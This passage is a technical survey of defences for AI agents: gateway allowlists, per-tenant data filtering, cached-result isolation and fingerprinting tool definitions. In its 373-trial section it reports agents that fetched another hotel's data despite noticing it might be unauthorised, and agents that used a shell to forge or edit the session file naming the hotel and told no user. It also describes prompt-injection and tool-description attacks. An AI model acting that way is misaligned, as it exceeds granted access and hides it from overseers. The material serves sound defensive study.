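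Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a record of what the agent has already done in the session. The gateway has a list of forbidden pairs of action types, and once the agent has performed one type in a pair, the gateway refuses the other for the rest of the session. Some leaks take three steps, such as reading a document, copying it into a shared file and then sending the file to someone, so Muruaga also forbids longer sequences. The test domains needed between three and nine forbidden pairs each. In one benchmark, removing a single pair let 39.9% of data-theft attacks succeed, compared with none under the full set. Because the record covers only one session, an attacker can still have the agent read data in one session and send it in another.

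The support agent's four tools form six pairs, and four of those pairs let it read private data and then send text to someone. The platform can't forbid all four, because the agent has to read a customer's record to answer that customer, so it has to limit what the agent can send and to whom. The allowlist entry for email permits only the address on the customer's own record, and the entry for reading records excludes internal notes, which a hijacked agent might otherwise send to that customer.

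Some agents can work under stricter limits on their output. Silverlock's example is a finance agent that can post only a stored result containing a status and some totals, with no free text. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that checking each call stopped unauthorised actions, but sensitive data could still leave through a permitted destination. It addressed this by giving the model references to sensitive results, which the model could pass between tools without seeing the contents.

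Software can find many risky pairs of permissions before an agent runs. Suresh and Gao's checker examined all 28 pairs among eight permissions in a customer-service policy and found six that an agent must not hold together. It also found a permission to delete customers that no agent could obtain, because two of the policy's rules contradicted each other.

### How the gateway checks a call

Suppose the support agent tries to email a customer of tenant 7. The gateway should handle the request in this order:

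1. It verifies the agent's token, and takes the tenant from the token's issuer and the agent from its identifier. It ignores any tenant or role that the model puts in the request.
2. When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway returns only the four on its list.
3. When a call arrives, the gateway looks for an entry that matches the tenant, agent, server, tool and version. If it finds none, it refuses.
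4. It checks the arguments. For an email, it looks up the address on the customer's record and compares it with the recipient.
5. It obtains approval if the entry requires it, attaches the credential named in the entry and forwards the call. Silverlock adds that the gateway must send exactly the request it checked, with nothing changed in between.

Step 3 has to refuse calls by default. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any call that no rule allows, and applies rules that forbid a call before rules that permit it. AWS's policy engine works the same way. The system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead allows any call that matches no rule. Such a system can block known attack patterns, but it isn't an allowlist, because a new tool works until someone writes a rule against it.

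The gateway has to apply the same default to tool servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to MCP, makes any server without a registry entry unreachable. It also repeats its checks on each call, so the agent can't keep using a connection after losing the right to it.

If the gateway can't read the allowlist, it should refuse the call. Muruaga requires the same when the audit log is unreachable. Under this rule, an outage in the policy service would stop all 120 agents, so operators may want to keep a signed copy of the lists at the gateway for a few minutes. However, a newly revoked entry would keep working until the copy expired.

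A refusal should include a reason so that an honest agent can try something else. Suresh and Gao's system also counts refusals against the agent. By default, the agent loses permission to change anything after two suspicious events, and all access after three. That limits an attacker probing for gaps, but it might also let an attacker shut down an agent by planting text that provokes three refusals.

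The checks are fast compared with a language model, which usually takes at least half a second to respond. Suresh and Gao measured a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds for each step, and Uppala measured about 1.5 milliseconds to produce a filtered tool list. Both measurements exclude network delays.

### Why hiding tools or instructing the model is not enough

Putting the allowlist in the model's instructions reduced the use of forbidden tools in a test by Uppala, but did not eliminate it. Uppala tested three small models on 200 requests, each designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the controls and issue a refund. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases. When the instructions listed every allowed tool and prohibited the rest, the rates fell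 to 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0%.

Those figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to call some tool every time. In another test, the models were allowed to decline requests that their allowed tools couldn't satisfy. With the list in its instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 13%. Newer models may do better than either. Even so, an attacker can keep trying, and the operator can't know in advance which wording will work.

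*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they followed complex instructions better, and that attacks succeeded on average 90.55% and 79.05% of the time against two kinds of agent.

Hiding forbidden tools, as in step 2, works better than instructions but does not enforce the allowlist. An attacker's text can give a hijacked model the name of a tool it has never seen listed. Uppala's gateway therefore checks again when the call arrives. Its rate of forbidden calls was zero for all three models, and the design would give the same result for any model.

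Hiding tools is still worthwhile, because a tool's description can itself carry an attack. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Some showed the agent every tool at once, while others let it search for the tools it needed. With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often on the gateways with search, almost entirely because fewer attacks from malicious tools worked. But search only reduces what the agent sees, and the agent may still be able to find and call a tool it shouldn't have.

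### Routes around the gateway

Calls to some tools never pass through the gateway. Shi and colleagues point out that their system, when run as a separate proxy, can't control tools built into the agent's program, such as a file editor or a code runner. Operators can disable these tools or install the check inside the program as well.

The platform's network boundary should let the agent's container connect only to the gateway and the model provider. This rule has to cover any programs the agent starts, or a small script could bypass it. The tool servers should accept connections only from the gateway. The allowlist is still necessary because the traffic is encrypted, so a network rule usually can't distinguish reading a record from deleting it.

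Silverlock recommends building the two controls so that they fail independently. If a bug in the gateway lets a forbidden call through, the network should still block unapproved destinations, and a mistake in the network settings should not give the agent any new tools.

### Agents that call other agents

An agent may start another agent, or subagent, to do part of its work. The subagent should have no more permissions than its caller. Muruaga gives the subagent the intersection *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, where *A*₁ is the caller's set of permitted actions and *A*₂ is the set for the subagent's role. The subagent must also observe both its own forbidden combinations and its caller's.

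A subagent must also inherit its caller's argument limits. If the support agent may read only one customer's tickets, a subagent it starts to summarise them gets only ticket search, restricted to that customer. Suresh and Gao apply the same principle to time and quantity, so a subagent's permission can't last longer than its caller's or allow more calls, and each handover reduces the number of further handovers allowed. The platform must calculate these limits itself, because a hijacked caller would request looser ones.

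The rule is easy to forget when an agent asks an existing agent for help instead of starting a new one. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a web-search agent and an agent that controlled a door lock. Hidden instructions made the search agent ask the lock agent to unlock the front door, and it did. The lock agent acted as a confused deputy for the search agent, which had no access to the lock.

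On the hypothetical platform, a hijacked support agent could ask tenant 7's billing agent for a refund in the same way. If the billing agent can handle the request using only tools on both agents' lists, it can do nothing for the support agent, because the lists have no tools in common. If that is stricter than the tenant wants, the tenant could give the support agent a fifth tool, which submits a refund request for a person to decide. The new power would at least be visible on the support agent's own list.

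Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends checking each request against the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

### What experiments have found

Researchers often test these controls on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Its 949 attacked cases pair these tasks with hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something else. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the change in the share of tasks completed without an attack.

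| System | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Not compared here | 39.1% | 0% | Tested on other benchmarks |
| Progent, developers' test | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | −3 points |
| Progent, rerun on banking only | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 5.6% | −16.7 points |
| NOMOS, banking only | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 0% | −8.3 points |
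| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, labels each tool by attributes such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output can be trusted, then tracks how information flows between tools. One rule stops an agent from making a sensitive change after it has read unverified outside text. It would block many attacks, but it would also block a legitimate request to pay a bill that arrived by email.

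Ji and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work with different benchmarks, so it is unclear how much achieving the 0% result would impair that work. On one benchmark, correct tool use fell from 73.0% to 68.3% overall, and from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that needed two tools. They switched the labels and rules off in the test with several cooperating agents, so the good results there don't show how much work the rules would block.

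Progent, from Shi and colleagues, has a language model write rules for each task, covering both tool names and arguments. A solver then checks every later change to the rules. The system applies a change automatically if it only narrows what the agent may do. Other changes, which made up 6% of the total, require approval. A simpler defence that filtered tools by name was less secure and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it had to allow or block each tool entirely.

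Other researchers, including Yu and colleagues (see the table), got weaker results from Progent's automatic version. Suresh and Gao found that agents using it completed 68.0% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Both teams were promoting competing systems, but Yu and colleagues' explanation is convincing. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks in their rerun involved two requests to pay a bill, such as "pay the bill, like last month". The requests didn't name the recipient, so rules written from them couldn't specify one. When Muruaga tested Progent with hand-written rules, no attacks succeeded and agents completed about as many tasks as with Muruaga's own system. The weakness therefore seems to be in how the model writes the rules, not in how Progent enforces them.

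In NOMOS, a model writes the rules once from a company's written policy, and ordinary code then checks them. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. One proposed rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the tools for identifying customers. A person or a program should check machine-written entries for errors like this before the gateway enforces them.

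Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules by hand from the benchmark's tools and tasks, and fixed them before the tests. A real platform can't list every task in advance, so its rules would probably disrupt more ordinary work than AgentCap's did. The remaining attacks against GPT-4o either aimed to change only what the agent wrote to the user, or relied on arguments and data fields that the rules didn't cover.

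Muruaga's test comes closest to the assumption that the attacker controls the agent. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the attack didn't depend on a model falling for the injection. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and other unwanted changes from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In separate tests under attack, the defence reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the calls that needed approval.

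None of these systems can determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the agent under NOMOS followed the attacker's instruction to make a payment but sent it to someone the account had paid before, so the policy allowed the payment.

Yu and colleagues traced nearly all of NOMOS's lost work to tasks in which the agent had to act on something it had found by reading, such as an account number in a bill. The support agent has this problem whenever it emails a customer. If its allowlist accepted only addresses the employee had typed, it would block most legitimate emails. If it accepted any address the agent had read, an attacker could put their own address in a ticket. The gateway can avoid both problems by looking up the address on the customer's record, provided nobody can change that record through a ticket.

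## Confining an allowed tool to one tenant

An allowlist can let an agent read reservations without limiting whose reservations it reads. Suppose a booking platform treats each hotel as a tenant, and its agents look up bookings with a tool that takes a hotel number. A manager who runs three hotels is working on one of them. The gateway checks that the tool is on the agent's list, and the tool checks that the manager may see the requested hotel. But the language model supplies the hotel number after reading text written by guests and suppliers. That text could lead it to request one of the manager's other hotels, and both checks would still pass.

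Baig and colleagues studied this gap on a working hotel-management system. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs it, so they have an interest in the design looking good. They still report many results that count against it.

### How far one injection reaches

In the usual design, the tool takes a tenant as an argument. It returns that tenant's rows if the caller is entitled to access them and rejects the request otherwise.

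This is safe for an ordinary program because its code decides what *t* is. To change *t*, an attacker would have to change the code or steal the caller's credential. An agent's choice of *t* depends on everything the model has read, so an attacker who gets text in front of the model can have the agent request each permitted tenant in turn. One successful injection therefore reaches

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over all *t* in *Ent*(*p*).

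The attacker can get every row of every tenant the caller is allowed to see, regardless of which tenant the user was working on. For the consultant who manages tenants 3, 7 and 12, that means every row from all three.

Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy, meaning a confused deputy that may choose differently on each run and can't reliably separate instructions from data. Older remedies for confused deputies rely on the program to identify whose authority it is using. A model can't do this reliably, because an attacker can also claim to speak for the user in text the model reads.

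### Taking the choice away from the model

The remedy that Baig and colleagues propose has five parts:

1. The tool has no tenant argument. The agent can ask for reservations by date or status, but no valid call can name a hotel.
2. The server works out the tenant from a signed token and from nothing else in the request. A proxy removes any header in which the caller states its own identity.
3. A layer below the tool adds the tenant filter to every query, so the person who writes a new tool can't forget it.
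4. The same filter applies to every table that a query joins, not only to the first one.
5. All results pass through one function that hides personal details the task doesn't need. It masks email addresses and phone numbers and reduces dates of birth to the year, but leaves guests' names, because a receptionist has to know who is arriving.

The second part depends on reading the token strictly. During development, the team found that its program accepted digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, and converted them to ordinary numbers. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could then give access to the same hotel.

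The third part matters because a filter could be missing in many places, up to 240 with 12 tools and 20 tables, and a missing filter exposes another tenant's data without producing an error. The fifth part reduces what an attacker learns if one of the others fails, though it doesn't separate tenants itself. In a sample of 500 real records, no full phone number, email address or date of birth got through.

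### Filters in the database and in application code

The filter can be in the database or in one module of the application. Baig and colleagues built both versions, which differ mainly in what happens when code bypasses the intended route.

| | Database applies the filter | Application module applies the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Changes needed | Row policies, or a view for each table | None in the database |
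| A developer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Code connects without using the module | The database still filters the rows or refuses the query | The code can read every tenant's rows |

Some databases have this kind of filter built in, called row-level security. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as "the row's tenant must equal the current tenant", and the database applies it to each query. MySQL, which the hotel system uses, lacks this feature, so the team created views, which are stored queries that include the filter, and gave the application's account permission to read only the views. When the account tried to read an underlying table, MySQL denied access.

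According to the documentation of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, row-level security never applies to superusers or accounts with a special bypass attribute. By default, it also doesn't apply to the account that owns the table. Applications often connect with the same account that created their tables, and the rules would then have no effect. Operators should give agents' tools an ordinary account that owns nothing, and can also set an option that applies the rules to owners.

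In the application version, one module builds every query, and the database cursor rejects queries written as plain text. A forgotten filter therefore causes a crash that a developer will notice. But the application's account can still read everything, so any code that opens its own connection can too. The hotel company runs this weaker version in production because the stronger one needs a change to the main database that the company has tested only on a local copy. An automatic check of the source code found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module, but the company has to repeat the check whenever the code changes.

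### Reused connections

The database needs the tenant's identity for each query, and the application usually supplies it by setting a variable on the connection. Opening a connection is slow, so most applications keep a pool of open ones and reuse them across requests. If the application sets the variable for tenant 7 and returns the connection to the pool without clearing it, the next request on that connection may run as tenant 7 even though it came from tenant 8, with no sign of the error in the queries or the audit log.

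Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for each request. They had expected the added delay to be negligible, but measured it at 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their measurements went through a VPN, so a database in the same building would respond much faster. They now think a pool that resets the tenant every time it hands out a connection would be better, but they haven't built one.

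Some pools make the problem worse by lending a connection for a single transaction instead of a whole session. PgBouncer, a common pooling program for PostgreSQL, offers this mode and lists the ordinary command for setting a session variable as never compatible with it. According to PgBouncer's changelog, before version 1.26.0 a client that changed `search_path`, which tells PostgreSQL where to look for tables, could affect other clients that later used the same connection. Platforms that keep each tenant's tables in a separate schema often use this setting to choose the tenant.

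Newer versions of PgBouncer restore more of these settings for each client, but probably not a custom variable that the platform created to hold the tenant. Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) explains that PgBouncer can track only settings whose changes PostgreSQL reports back. Setting the tenant inside each transaction with PostgreSQL's `SET LOCAL` command is safer because the setting lasts only until the transaction ends. If a mistake leaves the tenant unset, the row policy should return no rows.

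Any code that can send its own commands over the connection can change the variable. SQL Server lets the application lock the value for as long as the connection lasts, but MySQL has no equivalent. An agent with a free-form query tool could therefore bypass the filter on MySQL, which is another reason to keep such tools off its allowlist.

### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested whether the tenant argument makes a difference by giving agents hotel tasks and three versions of the tools. In the first, the reservations tool took a hotel number and checked it against the user's entitlement. In the second, it had no hotel argument and read the hotel from a session file. The third added a standing instruction to the first, telling the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

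The user was authorized to access data from three hotels and was working in one. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log, rather than the agent's own account, showed that a tool had returned a row from either of the other two. Some trials contained a fake system instruction or an instruction hidden in a guest's note, and a few were harmless controls. In the most revealing trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures on the plausible pretext of preparing a comparison. The table shows how many of those pretext trials leaked.

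| Model | Hotel argument | No hotel argument | Hotel argument and prompt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

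When the tool accepted a hotel argument, agents tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials, and the tool returned it in all 26. The other 15 trials didn't leak because the GPT-5.6 models declined to try. Several agents noticed that the request might not be authorised and fetched the data anyway.

Without the argument, no call through the tool reached another hotel. All 12 leaks happened because the agent had a shell and could change the session file that named the hotel. Five agents wrote a new file and seven edited the existing one. None told the user. The first detector looked for unfamiliar file locations, so it caught only the five new files. The researchers found the other seven by checking which hotel was in effect at each call.

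The real hotel system keeps the user's entitlement in a signed token, which an agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. In a separate test, its server refused all seven kinds of missing, forged or altered identity that the researchers tried. They didn't test whether it accepts a valid token, so a server that refused everyone would have produced the same result.

As another workaround, some agents used the session file from a neighbouring trial. The log then recorded their actions under the trial that owned the file, and one Claude trial at first appeared to have obeyed an injection because another agent had used its file. A platform whose log identifies agents only by the credential they present would likewise record actions taken with a stolen credential under its owner's name.

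The totals combine results from models that the researchers tested unevenly. They tested the prompt rule against the pretext only on Claude and GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 leaked nothing even without the rule. So the only evidence that the rule helps against the pretext comes from Claude, where leaks fell from 18 of 18 to none. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the rule would have restrained Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini. Even across all 33 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 10%.

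The injection results have a similar gap. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini obeyed the fake system instruction in all 36 of their trials with the plain hotel argument, while Claude and GPT-5.6 never did. No injection succeeded in 108 trials with the other two versions of the tools, but all 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had already refused the same injections without extra protection. The best evidence for removing the argument is therefore the tool's definition, which leaves no way to request another hotel, and the 24 pretext trials in which agents tried to get around it and failed every time.

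It is also unclear how much the shell mattered. The researchers ran Claude 15 times with a shell and 15 times without one, and it altered nothing in any trial. An agent needs some way to write files before it can forge one, but it won't necessarily use that access to do so. Since operators can't predict how the next model will behave, they should keep tenant information where no agent can write.

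### A credential for one tenant would also have worked

The 26 leaks were possible only because the user's credential covered three hotels. If the manager had first chosen a hotel and received a token for that hotel alone, *Ent*(*p*) would have contained one tenant, and the tool's existing check would have refused all 26 calls, even with the argument left in place.

Baig and colleagues' formal goal is that every row an agent receives belongs to some tenant in the caller's entitlement. The 26 reads met that goal because the manager was entitled to all three hotels. The experiment counted them as breaches because it applied a stricter standard, which limited reads to the one hotel the user was working in. The researchers acknowledge that meeting their formal goal doesn't guarantee meeting this stricter standard.

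Removing the argument doesn't guarantee that the tool is confined to one tenant either. In the paper's formal design, the filter admits every tenant in the entitlement, so a reservations tool with no hotel argument could return bookings from all three hotels. In the experiment it returned one hotel's bookings because the session file named only one. For users with several tenants, the paper suggests a separate tool that lists them and lets the caller select one. If the model can call that tool, however, an injection can make it select a different tenant, which reopens the original gap. The user has to make the choice outside the conversation, as in the earlier consultant case.

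Removing the argument is still worthwhile when each token covers one tenant, because someone can omit the check on the argument or get it wrong. Removing it matters more when the tools, like the hotel system's, reach the database through an account with access to every tenant's data. In that case, the user's token restricts access only if the code below the tool uses it to filter the rows.

If an outside tool requires an account number, the gateway can hide that argument from the model and fill it in itself, as in the earlier delivery company example.

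### Joined tables and slow queries

The hotel company's data shows how often a filter on the first table alone would fail. A query for a hotel's reservations usually joins a second table to get the guests' names. The company's hotels share a guest registry, so a returning guest's booking at one hotel may point to a record that another hotel created. Baig and colleagues found that this happened in 15.72% of rows for the worst pair of tables, and every such record they inspected had a name and a phone number. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one hotel to another at least once. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so an operator can't judge the risk without measuring each link.

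Filtering the joined table stops the leak but presumably leaves some bookings without a guest's name. A platform that wants hotels to share guest records would have to state that as an explicit rule. Rows with no tenant cause a similar problem. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant, and the filter hid them from everyone. This is safe, but an agent asked for a total would give a badly wrong answer.

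The filter can also slow queries. A database uses an index to find one tenant's rows quickly. When the filter has to allow a list of tenants, the obvious ways to write it pass the tenant column through a function, which prevents the database from using the index to look up individual tenants. One such query, with three tenants, took 5.8 seconds. A version that put the list in a small temporary table and joined it took 0.1 seconds. This worked only where the tenant column had an index, and about a fifth of the tables lacked one.

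The production system filters in application code, and its queries went from about 1.1 seconds for a user with ten hotels to 10 seconds for one with 15, because MySQL switched to a worse query plan. Database views are the stronger design, and the form of query they would use took only 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels. Most of the extra time in production came from a missing index on deleted rows, not from separating tenants, though the researchers couldn't add the index to confirm this.

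If each token covers one tenant, the filter is a simple equality check, which avoids the difficulty with lists. Even then, the production version took 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the view version, so the operators would still need to check how the database runs the query.

### Searching documents

An agent that searches documents has the same problem without anyone naming a tenant. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the question, and another tenant's document may match best. Arceo and Narsing therefore require two conditions for a document *d* to reach a user *u* who asks a question *q*:

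relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. In their design, the platform labels each document with its owner when it arrives, and the search server checks the label against the user's identity. The label has to come from the uploader's verified identity and stay fixed afterwards, since the check is only as good as the label.

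The check happens in the search, not in the model, so the wording of a prompt can't affect it. Without the check, 62% or 80% of the 90 prompt injections tried against each arrangement retrieved another tenant's documents, depending on where the agent's loop ran. With the check, none did. It added about 19 milliseconds, most of it spent confirming the user's identity.

The quality of the results depends heavily on when the search engine applies the check. Some engines can restrict the search to permitted documents from the start. Others find the best matches among all tenants' documents and then discard the forbidden ones, which is just as secure but may leave no results. Suppose the hypothetical platform's 40 tenants have equal numbers of similar documents. If the engine fetches the 25 best matches and then filters them, a tenant keeps fewer than one on average. When Arceo and Narsing measured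 this effect, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the first five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 text passages to 10% with 1,000 passages and 0.2% with 50,000.

They recommend an engine that filters first. In their tests, a separate index for each tenant also found all the relevant documents, and it leaves no shared collection for a faulty filter to expose. Separate indexes may be simpler for 40 tenants, but with thousands of small tenants, the cost of running them becomes a stronger reason to share one.

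### Conversations and memory

Text that an agent has already retrieved stays in the conversation, where no database filter applies. If the consultant asks about tenant 7 and then switches to tenant 12 in the same conversation, tenant 7's data is still in the model's context. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, not to track who may see what. It cites a study in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions.

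Arceo and Narsing store each conversation under its tenant and check authorisation again at every turn. The repeated check catches a user whose access has ended since the conversation began, but what the model has already read stays in the conversation unless the platform also checks the stored messages. Their experiments measure only search and don't test conversations. The simplest safe rule is to start a new conversation whenever the tenant changes. If the platform summarises long conversations, each summary needs the same tenant label as the messages it replaces.

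Agents may also save notes in a shared memory for later tasks. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial shared-memory service that let a customer restrict notes to one team of agents. But when an agent asked for a note by its identifier, the server checked only the tenant, so the agent could read notes belonging to another team in the same tenant. The operators fixed this within a day, and a retest found no such reads in 36 attempts.

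Search had a separate fault. Searches restricted to one team returned other teams' notes in 72 of 164 attempts, although they used a key that was valid for the whole tenant. Margalit and colleagues ran all these tests inside a single tenant, so the results don't measure how well MemClaw keeps tenants apart. But they show that two routes to the same data can enforce different rules, so a platform has to check its tenant filter on each route.

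### Cached results

To save time, a platform may cache a tool's result and return it when an agent repeats the call. Arceo and Narsing name cached tool results as a way for data to cross between tenants, but offer no separate design for the cache. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) traces the problem to cache keys, the labels used to look up cached results, that don't include the tenant or session. An agent that receives another tenant's result may pass it on through its other tools.

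Removing the tenant argument makes this mistake more likely. Without a hotel number, a request for the next 20 reservations is identical for every hotel, so a cache keyed only by tool and arguments would return the first hotel's bookings to all the others. As with cached tokens, the key has to include the tenant, and also the user or role if different staff are allowed to see different data. The platform should check permissions before it looks in the cache, or a user who has lost access could still get old results.

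*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends never sharing caches between users and dividing document indexes by tenant. Separate caches are especially sensible when the cache reuses an old answer for a new question that is only similar to the original. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) found that the loose matching that makes such caches useful also lets an attacker create false matches.

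When many requests begin with the same text, model providers also cache their computations for that text and charge less to reuse them. A faster answer, or any report from the provider of how much it reused, can reveal that someone recently sent the same text. Providers generally limit each cache to one customer account, so tenants share a cache if the platform sends all their requests under one account.

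*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether one user could detect another's text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. When two users had their own accounts at a provider, neither could detect the other's text. When both went through OpenRouter's shared credentials, detection was sometimes possible at all three providers tested, though at OpenAI in only 4.8% of attempts. It was no longer possible when OpenRouter used each customer's own key. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that none of five open-source gateways gave customers separate provider credentials by default.

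An attacker can usually learn only whether someone has sent a text the attacker already has, such as a confidential template. In one controlled test, however, Sun and colleagues recovered a short secret they had planted. The platform's key for the model provider is therefore a shared credential and belongs in the inventory, although it gives no access to any tenant's records.

Separate provider credentials help only if the provider also keeps their caches separate. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, enough for 40 tenants. OpenAI separates caches only by organisation, and a customer can't buy more organisations online.

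Where separate accounts aren't practical, the platform can add a label for each tenant that the provider includes in its cache key. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, recommend this over disguising the difference in speed, which they show can still leak through the timing of other requests. The platform has to set the label because the provider doesn't know which tenant a request belongs to. If the label comes after the instructions that all tenants share, most of the savings remain. Sun and colleagues estimate that costs would rise by 1.7% to 2.5%.

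A provider's label may not keep tenants separate. Fahey explains that OpenAI's label only influences which server handles a request, so two tenants with different labels may still reach the same server and share its cache.

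## Approving changes to an allowlist

An allowlist that fits an agent's task may become too broad within a few months, as tenants ask for more tools and engineers loosen limits that keep blocking real work. Most of these edits are reasonable, but the platform needs a rule for which ones need approval, and nobody should be able to approve an expansion of their own access.

### What counts as a change

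Let *E*₀ be the set of calls an agent can make now, and *E*₁ the set it could make after an edit. Each call in these sets includes its tenant, arguments and destination as well as the tool's name. The edit adds

*D* = *E*₁ \ *E*₀,

which means every call in *E*₁ that is not in *E*₀. If *D* is empty, the platform can usually apply the edit at once, as Progent does with rules that only narrow an agent's access. On the support agent's list, these edits would all add calls:

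- a new tool, such as one that exports contacts;
- wider arguments, such as 200 search results instead of 20;
- a new destination, such as any email address that appears in a ticket;
- a later expiry date;
- an edit to the template for support agents, which can add calls for all 40 tenants.

Three kinds of change need approval even if *D* is empty. Removing an approval step lets the agent make existing calls without asking anyone. Altering a tool definition may leave the permitted calls the same but lead the model to use them differently. Widening a credential's scope may not let the agent do anything new, but someone who steals the credential and bypasses the gateway can do more with it. The platform should therefore make the same comparison for what the credential alone permits.

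*Approve the action, not the AI agent* (2026), a guide for operations staff, also calls for a new approval whenever the agent's model changes. That seems unnecessary for the allowlist. If the platform is already designed as if an attacker chooses every call, a new model can't add to *D*, though the operators should still test the model.

### Fingerprinting a tool definition

A supplier can change a tool's definition without changing anyone's allowlist. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's set of tools to change over time and only recommends that the server notify clients. In June 2026, Microsoft described the risk using the example of an invoice agent. A supplier's update keeps the tool's name and summary but hides instructions in its description, and the agent starts attaching unpaid invoices to its calls, all of which still go to an approved server. The US National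 Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use.

A fingerprint reveals such a change. It is a short string computed from the definition by a hash function such as SHA-256, and any change to the definition produces a different string. The gateway can use fingerprints as follows:

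1. When a reviewer approves a tool, save the whole definition as it arrived from the server.
2. Put its fields in a fixed order, replace internal references with the text they refer to, and compute the hash.
3. Store the hash with the server's configured address, the tool's version and the reviewer's name.
4. Fetch the definition again at regular intervals and compare the hashes.
5. If they differ, suspend the tool for every agent and show the tool's owner the old and new text side by side.

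MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a gateway that works much like this. It marks each tool as approved, pending or changed, and agents can call only approved ones. It hashes only the name, description and input schema, leaving out other fields that an MCP definition can also contain, such as a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations (hints about what the tool does).

A fingerprint that leaves out fields can miss hostile changes. In the personal project *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 tested 20 ways of computing the fingerprint against eight hostile changes and three harmless ones. Hashing only the name and description caught at most two of the eight. Hashing the complete definition caught seven, and the normalisation in step 2 cut the false alarms from three to one without missing any more attacks. Removing invisible characters as well eliminated the last false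 alarm, but the hash then missed an attack that used such characters to make the text look different to a reviewer than to the model.

No method caught the eighth change, because the definition pointed to a schema on another website and the attacker edited the schema there. The gateway should refuse definitions that depend on outside documents, or fingerprint those documents too.

Most of the changes had no measurable effect on the two models jkelly-dev1 tested, so the danger was often to the people reading the definition. But when a change loosened a tool's arguments, Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra made the call in all six, with an argument outside the approved schema. These samples are tiny, but the gateway doesn't have to rely on the model here if it checks arguments against its saved copy of the schema instead of the server's current one.

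The platform must tie the fingerprint to the server address in its own settings. Servers report their own names, so an impostor could copy a trusted server's name and definition, and the hash would match.

The platform should also set its own limit on how long the gateway waits before rechecking a server's list of tools. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, the server states how long clients may cache that list. In a simulation by jkelly-dev1 with a call every 30 seconds, a client that accepted a five-minute cache took five minutes to detect a hostile change, and nine calls went through in the meantime. When the client set its own limit of one minute, one call went through.

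Legitimate updates will cause most of the mismatches. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends sending a change with a new version number to an ordinary review queue, and alerting the security team if the definition changes but the version doesn't. An attacker who controls the server can raise the version number too, so the tool should stay suspended in both cases. But suspending a shared email tool stops 40 support agents from sending email. If the platform runs the tool server itself, it can avoid this by keeping the old version running until someone reviews the new one.

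### When the definition stays the same but the code changes

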